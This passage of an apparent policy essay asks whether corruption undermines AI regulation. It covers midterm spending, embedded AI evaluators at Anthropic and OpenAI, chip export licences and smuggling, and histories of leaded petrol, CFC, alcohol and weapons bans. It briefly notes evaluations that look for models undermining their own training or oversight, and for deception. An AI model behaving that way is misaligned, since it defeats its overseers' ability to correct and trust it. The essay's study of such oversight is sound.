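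The groups that favour regulation appeared to do better. In Colorado's 8th District, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost. In North Carolina's 1st District, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against the Republican Laurie Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and she also lost. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs supporters of AI and data centre regulation, won all six of its races, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

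But the candidates' party explains these results better than the source of their money does. Almost any group that had backed Democrats would have looked successful that week. Most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in close races lost, including some backed by Public First. In Alabama's 2nd District, its network had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in his primary, and the Democrat Shomari Figures beat him in November.

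We don't know how much AI mattered to voters in the 2026 midterms. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people named other issues, such as the cost of living and government corruption. Chow thinks opposition to data centres helped shape key races (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Hashim doubts that AI decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

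Hashim expects the election results to lead Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and official approval for the most powerful models. The day after the election, it looked as if Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 Senate votes that most bills require.

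They would also need the president's support. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, and even on the most hopeful count Democrats would be 11 senators and 29 representatives short. Hashim argues that Trump might sign a strong bill because he hates losing and may now blame the advisers who led him to this point. That is possible, but it is a guess about his mood. For now, there is still no binding federal law, which is the outcome some companies want.

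### Defeats for the industry and defeats for a faction

The argument from corruption assumes that the institutions behind AI laws are corrupt or captured. A long list of industry defeats would count against this if the industry had been united, but companies were often on different sides.

| Fight | Where the industry stood | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Mostly opposed; Anthropic gave cautious support after changes | The governor vetoed it |
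| SB 53, California, 2025 | Divided; Anthropic endorsed it | The governor signed it, a narrower law than SB 1047 |
| Freeze on state laws, 2025 | Big tech companies and investors in favour; Anthropic's chief executive opposed | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Divided; investors behind Leading the Future opposed it | The governor signed it in exchange for amendments |
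| SB 5, Connecticut, 2026 | A tech trade group opposed it | The governor signed it |
| Bores primary, New York, 2026 | Two camps spent against each other | The candidate with more AI money behind him lost |
| South Carolina Senate, 2026 | Leading the Future backed the Republican | The Democrat won |
| Data centre ballot measures, 2026 | Developers in both camps need data centres | Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 |

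How much a defeat tells us depends on whether the companies were united. In the earlier illustration, the lack of a frontier AI law raised the chance that Congress is captured on AI from 40% to 51%. Suppose that an honest Congress would have voted down the freeze on state laws 60% of the time. If the industry had been united behind the freeze, a captured Congress might have voted it down only 20% of the time, and the vote should lower the 51% to

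(0.51 × 0.2) ÷ (0.51 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.6) ≈ 26%.

But with the head of a leading developer publicly against the freeze, even a captured Congress could have voted either way. If we raise the chance that a captured Congress would reject the freeze from 20% to 50%, the estimated chance of capture is 46%, barely different from where we started. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that the same defeat can be strong evidence against capture or almost none, depending on what we assume a captured Congress would have done.

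The first calculation is probably closer to the truth than the second. Anthropic was one company among many, and the governors and child-safety groups who opposed the freeze did not depend on Anthropic. So the premise is false if it means the AI industry gets whatever it wants from American lawmakers.

In California, in New York and in the European code, companies pushed for softer text, and each time the final version was softer than an earlier one. This fits the greatest fear of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, which was missing or weak regulation. This evidence would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, but someone drafting the next bill doesn't need that much proof to expect the same pressure and a similar result.

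The premise that politics is corrupt also looks stronger for the White House than for Congress. Trump's December 2025 order gave opponents of state AI laws part of what the Senate had refused them five months earlier. By autumn 2026, his allies had opened what Curi calls a new front against Anthropic and safety advocates. An administration that sides with some AI companies against another might well write a law that binds the companies it dislikes and spares the rest, even if the industry as a whole hasn't captured it.

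None of these fights was about a ban on superintelligence. The nonprofit that Anthropic funds focuses on safety and transparency and favours stronger safeguards, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and a company can accept those. A ban would stop work that both OpenAI and Anthropic are doing, so donors who paid for opposing advertisements in New York might well pay for the same advertisements against a ban.

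The data centre measures are the closest example of both camps having the same interest, and voters won nearly all of them. But those voters had local reasons, such as electricity bills, and they decided directly. The United States has no national ballot measures, so a federal ban would depend on politicians whom the companies can lobby.

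## Corruption in enforcement: auditors, inspectors and export licences

Even if Congress passes a sound restriction on AI, with a low compute threshold and no loopholes, companies can still deceive auditors and inspectors or bribe them to keep quiet. A minister can exempt a friend's company, and a legislature that dislikes the law can leave the inspectorate without staff. Where the law depends on trade controls, officials in other countries may ignore smuggling because they see it as another country's problem.

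Exemptions leave written records, so researchers can study who gets them. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues examined about 7,000 requests from listed companies for relief from Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had given more to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had given more to Democrats were less likely. Better lawyers might explain the Republican donors' success, but not the Democratic donors' lower chances.

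False inspection reports are harder to study because a report of no violations looks the same whether the site is clean or the inspector is lying. To find out which is true, someone has to check the site independently.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor. The auditor measures what comes out of the factory's chimneys and pipes and reports the results to the state's pollution regulator. Before the experiment, each factory chose its own auditor, agreed a fee and paid it. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client, and one with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

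Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left about half under the old system and changed three things for the rest:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money instead of a payment from the plant.
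- Other engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers call back-checking.

In the second year, auditors under the new rules also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

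The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, describes audits as 80% more likely to be falsely favourable when the factory picked and paid the auditor. That understates the result, because an 80% fall means false reports were five times as common under the old system.

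To see how little the old audits were worth, take 100 plants, of which 59 exceed the limit. Auditors name seven of them and give the other 93 a clean report. If the seven really were violators, then 52 of the clean reports are false:

52 ÷ 93 ≈ 56%.

Even without the audits, a regulator would have known that a plant had a 59% chance of breaking the limit. A clean report lowered that chance only to 56%, so the regulator learned almost nothing from it. For every 100 plants, there were 52 false clean reports and 41 true ones. If the new rules cut the false reports by 80%, about ten would remain, and a plant with a clean report would have only a 20% chance of breaking the limit.

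Plants also cut their emissions under the new rules by about 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it tended to save these penalties for the worst offenders.

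Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so their results can't show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks had the largest effect. Two years may also be too short for plants to work out how to bribe auditors they did not choose. But the experiment is unusually strong evidence that auditors in the same state will report much more honestly when the plants they audit stop hiring them. Under the old system, the hope of being hired again seems to have been enough to corrupt auditors without cash bribes.

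More money for inspections may help less than better incentives. In a later experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists worked with the regulator to roughly double inspections at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator imposed few extra penalties, and pollution hardly fell. The regulator was already using its limited visits to find the worst polluters. So too small a budget does the most damage when an agency can't inspect even the most likely offenders.

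### Six AI companies hire their own auditors

The American government's main answer to the risks of frontier AI now relies on outside auditors too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do, including whether they break into other systems, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess those controls, and a committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure somebody fixes the problems.

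The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

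Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, much as companies did in Gujarat before the experiment. The accord is weaker in one way, because a bad report goes to the company's own board, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a factory. American regulators of aircraft and offshore drilling also relied heavily on the companies they oversaw, but they had legal powers they could choose to use.

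Two of the six companies had already made arrangements by mid-November. In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which means Accenture works inside the company. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays for the work directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also says the money should come from a shared pool or the government. Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has a business relationship to protect as well as a fee.

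Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gives the assessor more independence. In October six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as its staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, and it supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has plenty of other funding, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. In earlier evaluations it accepted free access to companies' models but no payment.

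In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

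| Assessor | Who chose it | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | Factory visits | Reported to the regulator, but feared losing the client |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | A random draw | Factory visits | Reported to the regulator, with back-checks |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much like an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
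| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Set areas, four months | Redactions and delays, but Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests, six weeks | Redactions and delays |

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four assessors credible and is glad that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. He thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but plausibly satisfies the accord, which suggests that the accord asks for little.

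The assessors have interests of their own. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. It also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

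The objection about authority is hard to answer because no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR in the building. The social ties are a weaker objection if everyone with the necessary skills belongs to the same small community, although they could still produce the deference that Beim found among bank supervisors in New York. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Beim's findings make it a mixed one.

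METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

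Anthropic's statement was literally true, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic told the public only that the number was below a round figure. The public learned how close it was because an outsider had read the private report and could talk about it. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Assessors can partly remedy this by saying whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

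The Gujarat reforms would be harder to apply to AI. Central payment is straightforward, since six rich companies could pay into a pool. Random assignment needs several qualified assessors without conflicts of interest, and there are few. A second team could do back-checks if companies kept copies of their models, but it would have no agreed limit to measure against. Whether a model would deceive its developers is a matter of judgement, unlike a particulate reading, and an assessor who wants to please a client can soften a judgement without writing anything false. Assessments would also depend heavily on what employees tell the assessor, and therefore on whistleblower protection.

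### Licences to sell AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the longest test so far of a binding restriction on something AI developers need, and they have had nearly every kind of problem the argument from corruption predicts.

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted country applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. It can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a limit on the number of chips or a promise not to resell them. BIS originally reviewed applications to send the best chips to China with a presumption of denial. Federal law keeps individual applications confidential, which protects trade secrets but makes favouritism hard to detect.

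The first big gap in the controls was a legal loophole. The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1. BIS closed the gap in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits.

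In April 2025 the Trump administration also required licences for the H20. It reversed course in July, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% going to the government. The following month BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, and the administration put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that pass through the United States.

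Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control law forbids charging for licences. The later deal used an import tariff, possibly to get around both problems. Nvidia responded to criticism of the first deal by saying that it follows the rules the government sets. Officials also argued that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on them instead of helping Huawei improve its own.

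These payments go to the Treasury and not to an official, so they are not bribes, but they give the government a reason to approve the exports. If Chinese companies bought 100,000 H200s at $30,000 each, a 25% share would be $750 million, about four times the annual budget of BIS in 2025. An agency that weighs national security against a payment of that size fits Lessig's analogy of a compass deflected by a magnet, even if every official is personally honest.

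### The Emirati chip deals and the president's family

Allegations of personal gain centre on the United Arab Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs both G42, an AI company that wants American chips, and MGX, a state-backed investment fund. The main events are not in serious dispute:

- In January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial. This is a cryptocurrency business that the Trump family started with partners including the family of Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year afterwards.
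- In early May 2025 one of World Liberty's founders announced that MGX would use the company's digital dollar, USD1, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.
- Two weeks later Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced a huge campus of AI data centres. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.
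- In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, to G42.

The digital dollars are valuable to World Liberty because the issuer can invest the real dollars it receives and keep the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion earns $80 million a year for as long as the buyer holds the coins.

Nobody has shown that the Emirates paid for the chips this way. The New York Times investigated both of the May 2025 deals and said it had no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other. World Liberty says its sale to Tahnoon's company had nothing to do with chips and that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in it. The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust, that he has no conflict of interest, and that Witkoff stays out of official matters that could affect his own finances. Trump said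 he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business.

There is also an innocent explanation for the chip sales. The administration wanted Gulf states to build their data centres with American technology instead of Chinese, and in November it authorised the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi company. Saudi Arabia had no known stake in World Liberty, so the Emirates might well have got their chips without one. But the Trump family's property business also has deals with a Saudi developer, which weakens the comparison.

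This evidence documents a conflict of interest, but bribery remains an allegation. A foreign official put a great deal of money into the president's family business while companies the official chaired needed the president's government to approve their chips. In the earlier bribery model, the deterrent to accepting this kind of favour, pF + v, may be close to zero for the president, because he is not covered by the federal law that makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions affecting their own finances.

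David Sacks, who supported the Emirati sales as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has faced similar questions. He kept hundreds of technology investments while in that job, according to a New York Times analysis from November 2025. He had sold some holdings and obtained ethics waivers for others, and he denied any conflict of interest. Disclosing an interest through a waiver is better than hiding it, but it also means that the government knew about the interest and let him carry on.

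### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a country that faces lighter restrictions, then send them on to China. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the scale of the smuggling. If somebody gathered them in a few places, 140,000 chips would be enough for almost five of the 29,000-chip training runs in the earlier example. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

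In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist.

In a larger case, prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers to China as part of sales worth $2.5 billion. According to the indictment, after the real servers had left, the group set up dummy ones for inspectors to see. An inspector who counted servers without switching them on would miss such a substitution. These are allegations, and Supermicro, which prosecutors did not charge, said the alleged conduct broke its own rules.

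BIS had few people to inspect those boxes. Grunewald and Fist report that it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Smuggling could happen under those conditions without any corruption. Foreign officials may also be unhelpful without being bribed, since American export rules are not their law. Some have helped anyway. Singapore charged three men with fraud over server shipments in February 2025, and Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips that July.

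### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have said that they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. In its report on a model released in December 2025, DeepSeek said the model had less general knowledge than the best American ones because the company had used less computing power to train it. A company has some incentive to blame foreign restrictions for its weaknesses, but DeepSeek was also admitting to customers that its product was behind.

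Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Export controls can't have caused all of that gap, because Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began.

By a rough calculation, the controls may have set China back by about six months. China has about 5% of the frontier AI chips in Epoch's count. Before the controls, it accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If Chinese companies would have had about a fifth of the chips without the controls, they now have about a quarter of the computing power they would have had. On the earlier estimate that effective compute grows 16-fold a year, making up that fourfold difference takes about half a year.

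This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch could not identify the owners of some chips, and some of those chips were probably smuggled to China, which would make the true delay shorter. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad and copy American models. Huang calls the controls a failure that mainly helped Huawei, and if Huawei's chips catch up sooner because of them, the delay will shrink further. Part of the recent shortage comes from the Chinese government, which has discouraged its companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the US government would allow.

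The export controls seem to have partly worked despite smuggling, legal workarounds and a licensing system with serious conflicts of interest. By the same arithmetic, if licences for H200s doubled China's computing power, they would remove about three months of the delay.

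## Bans on other technologies, and what corruption did to them

The chip export controls are only four years old, so their full effect is still unknown. Older restrictions have a longer record against which to check two premises of the argument from corruption, that corrupt institutions produce absent, weak or selective rules and that such rules don't slow the danger. The corruption in the five cases below ranges from paying cash to refinery officials to a government secretly breaking its own treaty.

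### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful cars. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, but it was cheap. One of the engineers, Thomas Midgley, calculated that GM could make about $36 million a year from the additive (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*). Midgley told fellow chemists in 1925 that no other available material would prevent knocking, although he had written three years earlier that alcohol and benzene also reduced it.

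GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test whether the exhaust was dangerous, and Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces how the terms changed. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to send its manuscripts to GM for comment. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, asked for the right to approve them, and the Bureau agreed. The Bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case of leaks. That October, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and the day after the fifth death the Bureau published findings that played down any danger to the public. Few cases come closer to the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for, because the companies put their demands in writing.

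New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years, other cities and states banned it more briefly, and production stopped for over nine months in 1925. The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of scientists, who examined 252 people and reported within seven months that they saw no good grounds for a ban. But they warned that wider use could be dangerous and urged the government to keep investigating.

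It left the research to Ethyl instead. The company's medical director, Robert Kehoe, taught that some lead in the body was natural and that the public absorbed far too little to be harmed. According to Kovarik, Kehoe and his laboratory dominated the science until the 1960s. After the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence against Kehoe's claims in 1965, he lost his research funding, and oil industry figures on a university board pressed his dean to get rid of him.

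The premise about bad rules therefore held for fifty years, while the federal government did almost nothing. It stopped holding in December 1973, when the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule meant to cut lead emissions from cars by 60% to 65% by 1980. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how Bridbord and Hanson drafted the rule as young officials. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and the main additive maker had Bridbord questioned under oath for two days. Other federal departments also fought the rule. Opponents warned that it endangered as many as 50 refineries, but only one closed, and it was small and old. A federal appeals court set the rule aside in January 1975 but upheld it in March 1976.

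Bridbord and Hanson credit independent research, supportive superiors and an environmental group whose lawsuit forced the agency to decide within 30 days. By then carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because new cars needed catalytic converters to meet air pollution limits and lead ruins converters. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, considers the converters the real reason for removing lead. If he is right, a split between two industries did more to protect the public than honest officials did. Both accounts may be partly true, because the health rule also reduced lead in fuel for older cars, which had no converters.

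The rules worked once they were in force. Lead in American petrol fell from about 200,000 tons a year in 1973 to less than 2,000 in 1995, according to EPA (1996), and a ban on the remaining road use took effect in January 1996. Leaded petrol remained legal for aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery and boats. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000, mostly because of the change in petrol.

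Mielke recalls that Minnesota's legislature wanted to ban leaded petrol in the 1980s, but federal law preempted a state ban, so the legislature petitioned Congress. After a hearing in 1984, the EPA cut the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.1.

Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to the UN Environment Programme's announcement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). By 2010 a single company, Innospec, made all of the world's tetraethyl lead, and it had kept some of its last customers through bribery. According to the US Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*, the company admitted to about $2.9 million in bribes to Indonesian officials. It also admitted to paying or promising at least $4 million in kickbacks to Iraq's former government and more than $1.5 million in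 later bribes to Iraqi oil officials. It paid another $150,000 to keep Iraqi refineries from approving a rival additive.

The bribes were a good investment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), alleged that Innospec paid about $6.3 million and promised $2.9 million more, for contracts that brought in $60.1 million in profit. The company settled without admitting or denying this, and paid American and British authorities $40.2 million in all. The SEC waived most of what it could have claimed because of the company's poor finances. If the profit figure doesn't already allow for the bribes, Innospec still came out ahead:

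$60.1 million − $6.3 million − $40.2 million = $13.6 million.

In the earlier bribery model, a company with those numbers would pay the bribes even if it were certain to be caught. Its executives had more to lose, since they could go to prison. A British court sentenced the former chief executive Dennis Kerrison to four years (later reduced to three), his successor to two years and a third man to 18 months, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Four sentenced for role in Innospec corruption* (2014).

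Indonesia planned to go lead-free in 2000 but did not do so until 2006. Peeples (2014) quotes a note in which the company put its sales to Indonesia after the planned date at $277 million. The company attributed the delay to "a number of reasons", but the judge called it a direct consequence of the company's actions, in remarks that the legal blog post *Supersize me* (2014) reproduces. Corruption therefore gave the company up to six more years of sales in Indonesia. The judge did not decide whether the bribes in Iraq had sabotaged the tests of rival products.

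Britain banned leaded petrol at home in 2000, but Innospec could still make the lead additive there and export it. A ban on production might have ended the trade much sooner. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the fuel first went on sale.

### Ozone-destroying gases

Governments dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) much faster. These cheap, stable gases were used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, argued that the science was too uncertain to justify strict rules, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Producers and users then formed a lobby group to resist further limits, and the federal government did little more for several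 years.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The following year DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs. It may have found the evidence persuasive, but it also had business reasons to change sides. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, it was well placed to sell substitutes, and a treaty, unlike an American law, would bind its foreign competitors. This was the kind of alliance Yandle described, between environmentalists and a company that expected to gain from the rule.

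The treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, was fairly weak at first. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then tightened it several times, requiring rich countries to end nearly all production by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. A common fund helped the poorer countries pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. This is the best historical support for the reply that a weak law can lead to a stronger one, though the falling price of substitutes also helped.

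Corruption reappeared when governments had to enforce the ban. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka, of the American agency NOAA, reported that annual emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Investigators found Chinese foam factories using it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. One factory owner told The New York Times that local officials phoned to warn him before inspections.

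Local officials could hide a factory from inspectors, but the gas it released could still be detected abroad. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The cheating lasted six or seven years and probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The measurements served as the back-checks that auditors in Gujarat had lacked. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, except perhaps in electricity use and waste heat.

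### Alcohol

From January 1920, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Millions of Americans still wanted to buy alcohol, and almost anyone could make it. The federal government hired many of its enforcement agents through political connections, paid them badly, and dismissed roughly one in twelve for misconduct such as bribery and extortion.

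Prohibition still allowed whiskey as medicine, which made the permits for it valuable. George Remus, a lawyer in Cincinnati, acquired distilleries and the permits to withdraw their stock, then sold the whiskey to bootleggers. He said he had paid a friend of the attorney general more than $250,000 for protection, but he still went to prison.

Nobody recorded illegal sales during Prohibition, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated drinking from its effects, such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness. They concluded that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. These measures are indirect, and drinking had already begun to fall during the First World War. But if the estimates are about right, Prohibition still reduced drinking by about a third, even though its enforcement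 was notoriously corrupt.

That is hard to square with the premise that bad rules achieve nothing. A similar result would do much less against dangerous AI, however. Suppose corrupt enforcement of a compute cap leaves developers with 65% of the computing power they would otherwise have had. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, as estimated earlier, they make up the difference in

ln(1 ÷ 0.65) ÷ ln(16) ≈ 0.16 years,

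or about two months. If they have only 30%, as in the first period of Prohibition, the delay is about five months. Every drink that somebody doesn't take does some good, whereas a single successful project may be all it takes to build superintelligence.

Prohibition lasted less than 14 years, even though a constitutional amendment, the hardest kind of American law to repeal, protected it. That amendment is the only one the country has ever repealed. Corruption and organised crime had discredited Prohibition, and during the Depression politicians wanted the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol. Status quo bias helps a ban survive, but not indefinitely if much of the public wants the product back.

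### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, largely through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The state itself was breaking the ban, so nobody needed to bribe officials to ignore the programme. Some of those involved apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too.

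In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police removed hospital records. Some Western scientists found the official story plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for about 17 years and had not stopped the largest programme of its kind.

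The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a rule that did not slow the danger. More than 180 countries have joined and few are known to have broken it, but many of them never wanted such weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty existed. The first senior defector from the Soviet Union's secret weapons program came forward 14 years after the treaty took effect, which is a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers to police AI research.

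### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most countries from acquiring them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members are not diverting nuclear material. The treaty is only part of the reason the number is low. Some governments gave up their programmes because the United States promised to protect them or threatened to withdraw its support, and others found the bomb too expensive.

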